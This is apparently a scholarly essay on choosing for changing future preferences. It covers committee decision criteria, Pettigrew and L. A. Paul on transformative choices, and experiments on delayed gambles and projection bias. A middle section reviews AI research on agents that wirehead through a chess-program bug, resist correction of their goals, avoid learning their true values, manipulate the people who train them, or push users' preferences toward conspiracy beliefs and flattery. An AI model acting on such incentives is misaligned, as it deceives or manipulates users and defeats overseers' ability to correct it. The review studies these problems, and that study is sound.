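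The hindsight criterion is to maximise the expected value of V_T, the committee's final judgment. Assumed permanence roughly approximates this criterion, because a committee that cared only about V_T and took its present opinion as the best estimate of its final one would act as if that opinion were permanent. A model of how the committee's opinion changes could improve the estimate.

Witsenhausen's only defence of letting the last judgment count for everything is that there may be a right thing to do, which the committee comes to know better with experience. He calls this optimistic, and thinks historians would accept it at best as "a slight trend under vast fluctuations". If, on this defence, the committee's opinion changes only because it learns, today's utility function already equals the expected final one, as in the models of adaptive utility. The hindsight criterion and assumed permanence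 then give the same answer for a commitment that nobody can revise, and differ only over plans that the committee can adjust as it learns.

If there is no final date, V_T may not converge to a limit. Witsenhausen's alternative is a limited look-ahead, in which the committee at date t takes the first step of the policy that maximises the expected value of V_{t+Δ}. Setting Δ to zero gives assumed permanence. A larger Δ makes the committee less shortsighted but more reliant on guesses about opinion further in the future. Δ could be the time to the next election, or the committee could combine several future dates if opinion moves in cycles.

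The committee could also maximise the expected sum of its judgments at all dates. Witsenhausen dismisses this as arbitrary, because the sum depends on the origin and unit the committee sets for each V_t. He doesn't mention that the hindsight criterion has a similar problem. If the final utility function could be any of several, the expected value of V_T averages over them, so it also depends on their units.

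### A commitment the later self will regret

Suppose a forty-year-old woman owns a wood and wants to keep it wild, but will want to build a house there when she is sixty. Today she can leave the decision open, pay for a covenant that permanently forbids building, or pay less for a planning permit that would let her build a better house.

| Choice at forty | What happens at sixty | Utility by her standards at forty | Utility by her standards at sixty |
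|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it open | She builds a plain house | 4 | 8 |
| Covenant | The wood stays wild | 8 | 2 |
| Permit | She builds a better house | 3 | 10 |

If she ignores the coming change, she expects the wood to stay wild without a covenant. She would rate that at 10, since it costs nothing, so she doesn't sign the covenant and builds a plain house twenty years later. Ignoring the change doesn't always keep her options open, though. If the council paid landowners enough to raise the value of the covenant to 11, she would sign it for the money without considering that she might regret it.

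A sophisticated planner, the kind Strotz and later Peter Hammond studied, foresees the change but rates outcomes by her present utility function. She knows that leaving the matter open leads to a house, which she rates at 4, so she signs the covenant, which she rates at 8, though she will regret it at sixty. If no covenant were available, she would leave the matter open, because she rates the permit at only 3. If she thought the change had a probability q of happening, leaving the matter open would be worth 10 − 6q to her, so she would sign only if q were above 1/3.

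If she scores outcomes by her later utility function, she buys the permit, so at forty she pays for a house she doesn't want built. If no permit were on offer, she would commit to nothing at forty and build the plain house later. The woman who ignores the change would do the same, so an observer could not tell the two apart by their actions.

None of these planners has to compare the last two columns of the table. Adding those columns gives 12 for leaving the matter open, 10 for the covenant and 13 for the permit, so the permit has the highest total. Doubling the numbers in the first of the two columns doesn't change any of her preferences at forty, but the totals become 16, 18 and 16, and the covenant now has the highest.

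*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) says that an agent can't prefer its future preferences to its current ones, because the future ones would then already be its current ones. This could be used to argue that the woman must use her present utility function. The claim is true by definition, but it doesn't determine what that function contains. She may care at forty about having what she wants at sixty, in which case 4, 8 and 3 are the wrong numbers for her.

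Miller and Yampolskiy discuss artificial agents whose discounting leads to reversals like those Strotz studied. With a weight of 1/(1 + t) on a payment t days away, their agent plans on Monday to wait for 30 on Wednesday, but on Tuesday it takes 16. A sophisticated agent could prevent this by rewriting its weights as 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday the two payments would then still have Monday's weights of 1/2 and 1/3, and the agent would wait for the 30. It could also make its later self less intelligent or less well informed, so that it would trust the old plan over its own judgment, though the lost intelligence or information may be a serious drawback.

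### Sharing the decision between selves

Pettigrew thinks that different cases call for different utility functions. His blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* gives three examples:

- You love Disney's water parks, and for £100 you can join a twenty-year waiting list for the best one. You know that you won't care for water parks by then. You should keep your money, so your later utility function decides.
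- You can choose today the immigration policy that your country will have in twenty years. You are liberal now but expect to become illiberal. You should choose the liberal policy, because you think your future view is mistaken.
- You can promise now to take your dream job abroad in twenty years, which would end a new friendship. You would like to have both in turn, but in twenty years you will value the friendship more than the job. Here Pettigrew thinks both views count, and that it matters how long you will hold each.

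To get these answers, he divides utility into three parts. O is what the agent now takes to be objectively valuable. E is the value that a self places on having something in her life, whether or not it is happening at the time. M is the value of an experience to the self who is having it. If the moments of her life from now on are 1, 2, …, n, the utility of an outcome is

U = O₁ + (E₁ + … + Eₙ) + (M₁ + … + Mₙ)

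Only the present self contributes an objective part, so the present, liberal self decides on immigration. The water park has value only as an experience, so the self who would be there decides. The landowner's choice depends on why she wants to keep the wood. If she thinks cutting it down would be wrong, her present view prevails, but if she just enjoys walking there, her later selves count too.

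By 2019 Pettigrew had come to favour a weighted average of the utility functions of past, present and future selves:

U(outcome) = w₁u₁(outcome) + w₂u₂(outcome) + …

The agent combines this utility function with her present beliefs and maximises expected value. *Choosing for changing selves I* compares the selves to a group whose members take turns deciding. The current self inherited its power from earlier selves and will pass it on to later ones. It may favour its own values a little, but it owes something to the future selves who must live with its decisions, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for it. If the landowner counts only herself at forty, with weight w, and at sixty, with weight 1 − w, she should sign the covenant when w is above 8/13 (about 0.62) and otherwise buy the permit.

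That figure depends on the units in the table, so Witsenhausen's objection to sums applies here too. Pettigrew accepts that the method needs utilities that are comparable between selves, and the bigger the change, the harder it is to find outcomes that all the selves value alike.

A second objection comes from his own immigration example. Any positive weight on the later self gives some influence to values that the agent now considers wrong. She could set that weight to zero, but then she is using her present values to decide which selves count. The debt to past selves is also open to doubt. Someone who trained for years as a missionary and then lost her faith may owe her younger self gratitude, but it is not obvious that she owes it to her younger self to keep trying to convert people.

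A choice may also create the future self whose preferences are used to judge it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a form of this problem raised by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein. Sunstein and Richard Thaler had proposed that governments may steer people towards options that leave them better off as judged by themselves. But if an option changes people's values, they may approve of it afterwards only because their values changed.

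### Changes that an agent cannot imagine

L. A. Paul doubts that an agent can always make the forecast. She distinguishes two ways an experience can transform people. It can teach them what something is like when they had no other way of finding out, and it can change their core preferences. Having a first child may do both. Someone who decides whether to have a child by comparing how she would value each life must assign a utility to being a parent, but on Paul's view she can't know what that is like until she is one, and by then her preferences may have changed.

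Paul objects to using a utility function to reach or justify a decision, which requires utilities that come from something other than the choice itself. The argument does not dispute the axioms of expected utility. A person's choices about children can be consistent, and an analyst can fit a utility function to them.

In the blog post, Pettigrew replies that the agent can treat her later utilities as one more thing she is uncertain about. She assigns a probability to each combination of a state of the world and a set of possible utilities, then averages over all the combinations. This is close to adaptive utility, except that her tastes may really change. The method works if she has grounds for the probabilities. Parents can tell her how their lives and values changed, but she still has to judge how much she resembles them. Someone facing a change that nobody has been through has no such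 reports.

An agent can reduce some of its uncertainty about its values by thinking. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that under broad conditions an agent gains expected utility by refining its values before it acts. The theorem extends a familiar result about the value of factual information. They also show that when one player in a zero-sum game refines its values, the game can become one in which both players gain. But if Paul is right about parenthood, reflecting beforehand cannot replace the experience of being a parent.

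### Agents that learn what to value

Designers of artificial agents face a version of the same problem when they want an agent to learn its goals on the job. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that such an agent should have a list of possible utility functions and a rule for judging them by evidence. It scores each possible history h by

P(U₁|h)U₁(h) + P(U₂|h)U₂(h) + …

where P(U|h) is the probability that U is the right utility function given everything that happens in h. This resembles the hindsight criterion, since the evidence available at the end decides how much each function counts. But the designer fixes the rule P(U|h) at the start, so the whole sum is itself one unchanging function of histories. The agent's estimates change while its ultimate standard stays the same.

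An agent that seeks only a reward signal may try to take control of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that this problem disappears when an agent uses its own utility function to assess the futures it predicts, and that Dewey's agents can do so while still learning. These agents might still have a reason to drug the people they learn from, if that made their job easier. Dewey's proposal assumes that the designer can write a rule for evidence that gives the agent no reason for such manipulation.

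Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses an example from an Eddie Izzard sketch to show how easily a learning agent can go wrong. The agent thinks the right goal is equally likely to be making cakes or causing deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which goal is right before acting.

If the agent scores its future acts by its present, evenly divided values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking leads to either outcome with equal probability, so asking is worth 1. If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which is worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If it instead scores each future by the values it would have in that future, a cake is worth 1 when it knows cake is right, and three deaths are worth 3 when it knows death is right. Asking is then worth 2, so it asks. The landowner who scored a house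 by her present values was defending them against a change she opposed, but an agent that merely doesn't know what is right gains nothing from such a defence.

Scoring by later values doesn't stop the agent from avoiding the question if it already knows the answer will be "cake" but hasn't updated its beliefs to match. It expects 1 from asking and 1.5 from staying ignorant. To prevent this, Armstrong requires that no action change the agent's expected future probability for any utility function. He calls this condition conservation of expected ethics, and it corresponds to the rule that learning can't shift adaptive utility in a foreseeable direction.

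Even this is not enough. Suppose the agent can make three of whichever is easy, cakes or deaths, or one of whichever is hard, but doesn't yet know which is which. It will find out before it acts, so it expects to make three of the easy kind. These have a 0.5 chance of being the right goal, so their expected value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If someone told it that the right goal is the hard one, it would make one of those, for a value of 1. It would therefore avoid hearing this, although the news leaves cakes and deaths equally likely to be right. Armstrong's full condition requires the average to stay the same given any fact, such as "cakes are easy". An agent that meets this condition and scores its acts by its later values can't expect to gain by manipulating what it learns. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

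His other design handles changes of any kind. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, its new utility function becomes

v − E(v | it switches) + E(u | it does not switch)

plus a constant from earlier switches. If the agent expects 3 units of v after a switch and 10 units of u without one, the formula takes away 3 and adds 10, so it expects 10 either way. If it first arranged to get 8 units of v, the formula would take away 8. Armstrong proves that such an agent maximises u before the switch and v after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch. The proof assumes that the agent can achieve only a limited amount of utility, and that the signal to switch has a tiny chance of failing for good, which gives the last term its meaning.

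Before a switch, this agent plans as if no switch will ever happen. It would leave the landowner's matter open, although it knows exactly what will follow. A designer who wants to change an agent's goals should fear the sophisticated planner's covenant, so Armstrong has in effect deliberately built assumed permanence into an agent. The drawback is that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. It might also neglect the mechanism that updates its values, or build other agents that lack it.

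### Agents that can rewrite their utility function

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the agent itself the power to change its goals. At each step it chooses an action and also the utility function that it will have at the next step. They compare three ways to value the future:

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Does it foresee that a change will alter its acts? | What it does |
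|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at each step | Either way | Chooses a function that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Today's | No | Has no preference about changing |
| Realistic | Today's | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1, whatever happens on the board, by typing a certain command instead of a move. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts it by a factor γ, so the highest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The command gives the agent this total, and they prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to use it. The ignorant agent sees no difference between changing its utility function and keeping it, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent doesn't use the command, because it foresees that its later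 self would stop trying to win.

Everitt and colleagues' main theorem is that if a realistic agent chooses its first policy optimally, everything it later does will also be optimal by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, so their result covers every optimal realistic agent, however it breaks ties. They assume that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utilities depend on the modifications. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened.

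They concede that the realistic agent's success is "nearly tautological" because they measure performance by the original utility function. A designer can therefore use the theorem to make an agent keep its goals, but the theorem doesn't show that those goals are right. A realistic agent with a badly chosen utility function will resist correction, and one that is supposed to learn its values will want to stop learning.

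The result for hedonistic agents matters more for the hindsight criterion. If the landowner could take a pill that made her delighted with whatever happened to the wood, her final judgment would be as favourable as possible, so under the hindsight criterion she should take it. Scoring choices by later preferences is only plausible when the agent has little control over those preferences.

### Systems that influence the people they serve

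An assistant or recommender system may have that kind of control over somebody else. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose reward function, which scores each step as it happens, can change in response to the system's actions. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person might come to have.

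In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will show him the theories if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the second and third ratings outweigh the first. In another example, adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into that life and keep him there, even though he now rates each step at −10.

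Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Can lock people in or make them miserable |
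| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on better changes, and can still cause bad ones |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, with no influence allowed | Often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, for one step only | Limits the system without removing all influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | The designer has to know which set is right |
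| ParetoUD | All possible sets, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Often leaves nothing to do |

Using final reward means applying the hindsight criterion to somebody else. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings comes close to using final reward, since people judge an answer after reading it. They think this may help explain why models flatter their users.

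They also prove a theorem about real-time reward in a finite, deterministic setting with two reward functions, where the system can switch the person from the first to the second but never back. If the best long-run average after the switch exceeds the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the switch. The theorem requires a common unit because it compares averages under different reward functions, whereas ParetoUD only compares outcomes under the same function. In the landowner's case, if inaction means leaving the matter open, the covenant is worse than inaction by her later standards and the permit is worse by her present ones, so ParetoUD recommends doing nothing.

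Planning less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem either. A recommender that plans one step ahead may serve clickbait, while one that plans further ahead takes account of the trust it would lose. The choice of Witsenhausen's Δ therefore depends on the kind of influence each horizon can encourage, as well as on the uncertainty of distant opinion. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the system knows the reward functions and how they change. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even when the system does not have to forecast preferences.

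Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that a criterion which inaction always satisfies will often recommend inaction, and that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not always bad. They propose that a system maximise its estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change the person. One limit caps the conflict between short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another caps how much the person, judging by her final preferences, would wish things had gone differently. This second limit turns the hindsight criterion from a goal into a constraint, but the pill would still satisfy it, so the proposal relies heavily on their further requirement that the system not manipulate people. They present the model as a sketch, and a designer would still have to choose the measures and the caps.

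Other recent work disagrees about how closely an AI system should follow changes in people's preferences. In the model of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), anchoring an assistant more strongly to people's past preferences lowers the population's utility across a range of conditions, and faster updating may undo some of the harm. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow some shifts in a person's moral judgments and ignore others. Later answers should count if they reflect better-formed preferences, but the earlier answers may be the better guide if the person has merely stopped weighing all the information. To apply this rule, a forecaster has to know why the preferences will change as well as what they will become.

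## Laboratory experiments on predicted tastes and delayed gambles

Anyone who gives weight to future preferences, their own or someone else's, must first predict them. Some experimenters ask people to choose now between gambles that pay out at different dates, which tests the random-walk model's prediction that delay makes attitudes to risk less pronounced. Others ask people to predict what they will like later, then check those predictions.

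### Real gambles three months away

Noussair and Wu (2006), in *Risk aversion in the present and the future*, gave students at Emory University a list of ten choices between a safe option, which paid $10 or $8, and a risky one, which paid $19.25 or $0.50. The chance of the higher prize was the same for both options and rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person takes the safe option in the first four rows and the risky one after that, and each additional safe choice indicates more risk aversion. In the main version, 44 students filled in the list twice in one session, once for a gamble played that day and once for a gamble played three months later.

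Seventeen students made fewer safe choices for the later date, four made more, and 23 made the same number. If students were equally likely to change in either direction, there would be less than a 1% chance of a split this uneven. But the changes were small. Thirteen of the 17 changed their answer in only one row, and the average number of safe choices fell only from 5.43 to 5.20.

Discounting utility can't change a choice between options paid on the same date. But a student might discount the money itself and treat a delayed $10 like a few dollars today, and her utility function would be closer to a straight line over such small sums. To rule this out, Noussair and Wu doubled the prizes of a gamble two months away for ten students. Three were still more willing to take risks with the later gamble, and one was less willing. The students would have had to discount money at 6,300% a year to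 value the doubled prizes no more than the original ones.

The same ten students also filled in the list with the original prizes and a delay of two months and a day. Two were bolder about this gamble than about the one on the day itself, and two were more cautious. Nineteen students in all compared a gamble one day away with one two months and a day away. Five were bolder about the later gamble, and none was more cautious. The effect may extend beyond immediate payments, but the evidence comes from very few people.

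### Flatter utility or more optimistic probabilities?

Suppose a student makes six safe choices for today and five for three months' time. Her utility function may have straightened, as it would with a less certain target. Or she may give more weight to the chance of winning. If w(p) is the weight she gives to a probability p, as in prospect theory, she takes the risky option when

w(p)·[u(19.25) − u(10)] > [1 − w(p)]·[u(8) − u(0.50)]

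If u is √x and she weights probabilities correctly, she needs p above about 0.63 to take the gamble, so she makes six safe choices. If her utility function straightens to x^0.6, she needs only about 0.596 and makes five. She also makes five if her utility function is still √x but she treats a 60% chance as if it were 64%.

Noussair and Wu's list can't distinguish these two students. The difference matters because, in the random-walk model, delay changes the utility function but not how the agent weights a gamble's probabilities.

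Abdellaoui, Diecidue and Öncüler (2011), in *Risk Preferences at Different Time Periods*, measured utility and probability weighting separately. They asked people what sure amount they liked as much as a lottery when both paid out on the same date. Under a fixed, discounted utility function, this amount should not depend on the date, but people were more willing to take risks when the lottery was delayed. Delay had no significant effect on utility. The change came entirely from how people weighted probabilities, as they were more optimistic about winning delayed lotteries. Kemel and Paraschiv (2023), in *Risking the future?*, also found greater tolerance for delayed risks in an experiment that controlled for discounting and for when people learn the result. They too attribute it mainly to higher probability weights.

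So the random-walk target predicts the right direction for gains but the wrong mechanism. A different target-based model might do better. In LiCalzi's explanation of the Allais paradox, people take a sure £3,000 because being offered it moves their target towards that sum. If a delayed sure sum moved the target less, people would take more risks with delayed gambles, and an analyst using prospect theory might record this as a change in probability weights. None of these experiments measured targets, so this explanation is a guess.

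Other experimental estimates reject the assumption that one parameter can describe both attitudes to risk and trade-offs between dates. That is a reason to measure the two separately, but it doesn't show that the utility function for gambles changes with delay.

### The appeal of long shots

In 2002, Michael Sagristano, Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman had people rate the attractiveness of 20 gambles and say how much they would hypothetically bid to play each. One group imagined playing soon and another in the distant future. Compared with the first group, the second gave higher ratings and bids to gambles with a small chance of a large prize, and lower ones to gambles with a large chance of a small prize. The experimenters concluded that people who imagine a distant gamble pay more attention to the prize and less to the odds.

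They based this on construal level theory. Trope and Liberman argue in *Temporal Construal* that people picture distant events in terms of a few abstract features that seem essential, and near events in more concrete detail. In a gamble, the prize is supposed to be the essential feature and the probability a detail, so people should pay more attention to the prize when the gamble is delayed. But they could do that without their utility function becoming more linear, and ratings of this kind do not reveal the function's shape, so the experiment is weak evidence that the function changes.

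Savadori and Mittone, in *Temporal Distance Reduces the Attractiveness of P-bets Compared to $-bets*, tried the idea with real prizes. Students at the University of Trento chose between a 60% chance of €14 and a 2% chance of €400. Each student saw only one date, so nobody could guess that the experiment was about delay by comparing two lists. In a first experiment with 84 students, 79% chose the 60% chance when they would play the same day, and 57% when they would play a month later. A second experiment had 50 students for each of four dates:

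| When the gamble takes place | Chose a 60% chance of €14 | Chose a 2% chance of €400 |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 76% | 24% |
| Two weeks later | 70% | 30% |
| Three months later | 54% | 46% |
| Six months later | 44% | 56% |

This shift is far bigger than the one Noussair and Wu found, and it is hard to explain with the random-walk model. If a student is risk-averse over these sums today, greater uncertainty about her target should bring her closer to risk neutrality, but a risk-neutral person would still prefer the safer bet, because its expected value is €8.40 and the long shot's is €8.00. The model could explain a majority for the long shot if the target also drifted upwards, so that €14 came to seem too little. However, the majority at six months was only 28 students out of 50, which could easily be chance. People who are nearly risk-neutral may also ignore a 40-cent difference and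 choose more or less at random.

Slight probability weighting is enough to produce the switch. Someone with a linear utility function who weights the 60% chance at exactly 60% will choose the long shot if she weights its 2% chance at more than 2.1%.

Savadori and Mittone then looked for the cause with two questionnaires about imaginary gambles. Among 107 people, those who imagined playing three months later had less positive feelings about the safer bet than those who imagined playing at once. The two groups felt much the same about the riskier bet. The three-month group also rated the €400 prize less positively, although construal level theory predicts that distance makes a prize more attractive. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly in this experiment, perhaps because the questions about feelings came first.

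The other questionnaire had 629 participants and a delay of six months. Delay again made people more likely to choose the long shot. Adding a picture of the money did not strengthen the effect, as construal level theory would suggest, and adding a pie chart of the probabilities seemed to weaken it slightly, though not significantly. Savadori and Mittone conclude that a 60% chance becomes somewhat less appealing when it is delayed. Abdellaoui and colleagues had similarly suggested that people have weaker feelings about a distant gamble and so weight its probabilities differently. Both explanations concern how people react to odds and don't require a change in how they value money.

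### Delaying the investment but not the payment

A target for a given date should be equally uncertain whatever happens before that date. Nikolov (2020), in *Time Delay and Investment Decisions*, ran an experiment in Morogoro, Tanzania, that can be used to check this, although it was designed for another purpose. Each of 350 adults decided how to divide 2,000 shillings (about $1.30) between a safe cup, which returned the money, and a business cup, which returned five times the money or nothing with equal probability. Everyone made a binding decision at the start and was paid four weeks later, but the date on which they were handed the cash and put it in the cups varied from the day of the decision to four weeks after it.

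On average, people put 67% of the money in the business cup. Each week's delay in handling the cash added about 57 shillings, so a four-week delay added about 11% of the total. Uncertainty about a target at the payment date can't explain this, because the payment date was the same for everyone. Nikolov's explanation is that telling people when they will handle the money changes the reference point from which they judge gains and losses. If something like this also happens when the payment itself is delayed, part of the effect in the other experiments may be unrelated to later preferences.

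The date people learn the result may matter too. *Temporal Risk Resolution* keeps the payment date fixed and varies only when the lottery is settled. It finds that an account based on probability weighting fits the choices and predicts new ones better than an account based on utility. People in that work were more pessimistic about winning when they would learn the result later, whereas Abdellaoui and colleagues found more optimism when both the result and the payment were delayed. An experiment that delays both therefore measures a mixture of effects that may partly cancel.

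The value people give a delayed gamble can depend on whether they adjust for the delay or the risk first. Ayse Öncüler and Selçuk Onay asked people to state the sure sum today that they valued as much as a future lottery. Some first exchanged the future lottery for a lottery today and then named a sure sum for it. Others first named a sure sum at the later date and then exchanged that for money today. Under discounting with a fixed utility function, both methods give the same answer, such as 27 for the ten-year gamble between 100 and 400. Savadori and Mittone report that, in the experiment, people who adjusted for the delay first arrived at a higher value.

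### What people choose after the wait

Most of these experiments collected all of a person's choices before any time had passed, so they show how people treat distant gambles but not whether people still agree with their choices when the date arrives. In *The dissolution of temporal distance increases risk-taking*, Muda, Niszczota and colleagues (2018) had 137 people choose one lottery from each of 40 pairs, to be settled in four weeks. When the participants came back, they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again from the same pairs, with an immediate result.

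The average number of risky choices out of 20 rose from 10.2 on the first visit to 11.2 on the second, although the experimenters had expected people to take fewer risks. Most of the increase came from men, whose average rose from 9.8 to 12.0, while the women's average hardly changed (10.3 and then 10.7). Negative feelings were also stronger on the second visit. In a separate experiment, 85 people chose from the same lotteries twice in one day. Their average hardly changed (10.6 and then 10.8), which suggests that familiarity with the lotteries did not cause the increase in the first experiment.

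If the mean of her target stayed the same, the shop owner would do the reverse, switching from the gamble to the sure sum as year 12 approached. Muda and colleagues do not think their result contradicts the earlier experiments, because they followed the same people through a real wait instead of comparing different delays. But it is a reason not to assume, when predicting a later choice from an early one, that people will become more cautious as the gamble approaches. An older experiment by Nisan and Minkowich (1973) also went against the usual pattern. People preferred long shots for immediate play and safer bets for play in a week.

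### Nobody has tested the prediction for losses

Under the random-walk model, people should also take fewer risks with losses as the date moves further away. But in all the experiments on delayed gambles described above, the worst outcome was getting nothing. The nearest evidence on losses is a 1994 experiment by Marjorie Shelley, cited by Noussair and Wu, which found that people discounted lotteries consisting only of losses more heavily than lotteries over gains. This result concerns how much a delayed lottery matters compared with one today, so it doesn't show whether people would choose a sure loss over a gamble when both are delayed.

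An experiment on losses would fill a gap, and it could also help separate two explanations for the effect of delay. If delay makes people optimistic about probabilities in general, they should become more willing to gamble for a chance of losing nothing. If delay makes their target less certain, they should become less willing. Experiments on gains can't separate the two explanations so easily, because both predict more risk-taking.

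### Do people know what they will like?

The idea that people forecast their tastes badly is much older than these experiments. Frederick and colleagues trace it to the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who argued in 1889 that people have an incomplete picture of their future wants, especially the most distant ones. He thought people didn't imagine these wants vividly enough and forgot some altogether. On this view, a person may save too little for old age even if she cares about it as much as she cares about the present.

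Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell tested such forecasts in *Predicting a Changing Taste* (1992). They had people eat ice cream or plain yogurt while listening to a piece of music on eight consecutive days, and asked them beforehand how their liking would change. Tastes changed, but the correlation between predicted and reported changes was close to zero.

In *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (1990), Itamar Simonson had students choose snacks to eat at three weekly class meetings. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose one each week. The students who chose in advance seem to have overestimated how quickly they would want something else.

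Simonson thought people might also choose variety because they are unsure what they will want. Uncertainty alone gives an agent that maximises adaptive utility no reason to do so. Suppose a student is ordering snacks for three weeks and thinks that each week there is a 50% chance she will want crisps, a 30% chance she will want chocolate and a 20% chance she will want nuts. She will get what she wants 1.5 times on average if she orders crisps every week, but only once on average if she orders one of each. To prefer the mixture, she must expect to tire of crisps, enjoy variety for itself, or especially dislike being wrong all three times. The experiment recorded choices rather than forecasts, so it can't show which of these explains the variety people chose.

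### Projection bias

George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed a formula for mistaken forecasts in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state might be hunger, a habit or anything else that affects tastes. A person now in state s predicts that her utility in a later state s′ will be

predicted u(c, s′) = (1 − α)·u(c, s′) + α·u(c, s)

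If α is 0, she predicts her later tastes correctly. If α is 1, she expects her present tastes to last, which is the same assumption Witsenhausen's committee makes under assumed permanence. If α is between 0 and 1, she correctly predicts the direction of the change in her tastes but underestimates its size.

Take the traveller who rates Bangkok at 0.75 today and will rate it at 0.4 next year. If α is 0.5, she predicts a rating of 0.575. For next year she therefore books Bangkok over an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, which is worth 0.5, and regrets it when the time comes. She avoids the mistake only if α is below about 0.29. (The calculation relies on Cardiff and Amsterdam keeping their ratings of 1 and 0. Like any average of two utility functions, the formula needs a common unit.)

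The same bias can distort a forecast of risk attitudes. For the agent with a spending habit, the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 100 or 400 falls from 225 to about 208 after a year in which it spends 150. If the agent starts without a habit and α is 0.5, it will predict a certainty equivalent of about 215, so it will expect to become more cautious but underestimate by how much.

Someone with no bias can make the same forecast. If the traveller thinks her rating is equally likely to stay at 0.75 or fall to 0.4, her adaptive utility for Bangkok is also 0.575. We can't tell from one booking whether she is biased or reasonably unsure. Over many cases, she will be right on average if she is well calibrated, but will keep predicting too little change if she is biased.

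Read and van Leeuwen's 1998 experiment with fruit and junk food comes close to a direct test. They asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Some made the choice after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and the snack would arrive at one of these times too. The table gives the percentage who chose junk food:

| | Snack arrives when they are full | Snack arrives when they are hungry |
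|---|---|---|
| Full when choosing | 26% | 56% |
| Hungry when choosing | 42% | 78% |

People took account of how hungry they would be, which raised the percentage choosing junk food by 33 points on average. But being hungry while choosing also raised it by 19 points, although that hunger would be gone long before the snack arrived. If the percentage choosing junk food rises in proportion to its predicted advantage over fruit, then α is 19/(19 + 33), or about 0.37. This is only a rough estimate, but reasonable uncertainty about future hunger can't easily explain an effect of this size, since people know they tend to be hungrier before a meal than after one.

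Read and van Leeuwen let people choose again when the snacks arrived, and far more of them took junk food than had asked for it in advance. This overall shift looks like the reversals Strotz described, in which an immediate pleasure gets extra weight. Projection bias can't explain it, because some people were hungry when they first chose and would be full later, while others were full and would be hungry later, so their errors should roughly cancel.

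Kahneman and Snell's results don't fit the formula well either. Subtracting present utility from both sides shows that the predicted change is (1 − α) times the true change. Unless α is 1, people whose tastes will change more should therefore predict larger changes, and the correlation between predicted and actual change should be strongly positive, but Kahneman and Snell found almost none. If Simonson's students were really forecasting their tastes, they predicted too much change, which would require a negative α. The formula works best for familiar states such as hunger, where people know which way their tastes will move. Economists have also estimated α from purchases outside the laboratory.

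### Short delays and small prizes

The longest delay in these experiments was six months, and most were much shorter. For the shop owner, whose target moves with a variance of 25 a year, a three-month delay raises her certainty equivalent for the even chance of 20 or nothing from about 6.4 to 6.5. She doesn't reverse her choice between the two contracts until sometime between years 4 and 5. An experiment lasting a few months could miss such a slow change. A slowly moving target is also unlikely to be the cause of large changes in people's choices within six months, like those in Trento.

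Small prizes weaken the test further. After a gain of £10,000, the shop owner would give up only about half a penny to avoid the risk in an even chance of £20 or nothing. If people judged laboratory gambles by what they need to live on, they would be almost risk-neutral today, and a delay could hardly make them less risk-averse. Noussair and Wu's students were clearly risk-averse over $19.25, so they must have judged the gamble by some narrower standard. The stakes were small even in Tanzania, where 2,000 shillings was little more than 1% of the roughly $100 that participants had earned in the previous month.

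Apart from the adults in Morogoro and the office workers in Amsterdam, the participants were mostly students. A student's income and needs may change more in the next ten years than those of someone near retirement, so the preferences she is trying to predict may be less certain. She has also had less time to learn how her tastes change, so she may forecast them worse. Comparing age groups would help separate these possibilities, but only if the gambles were large enough to matter to each group. A week's wait for a snack is also weak evidence of how well anyone can predict what they will want after a serious illness or thirty years in the same job.

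## Purchase records and repeated surveys

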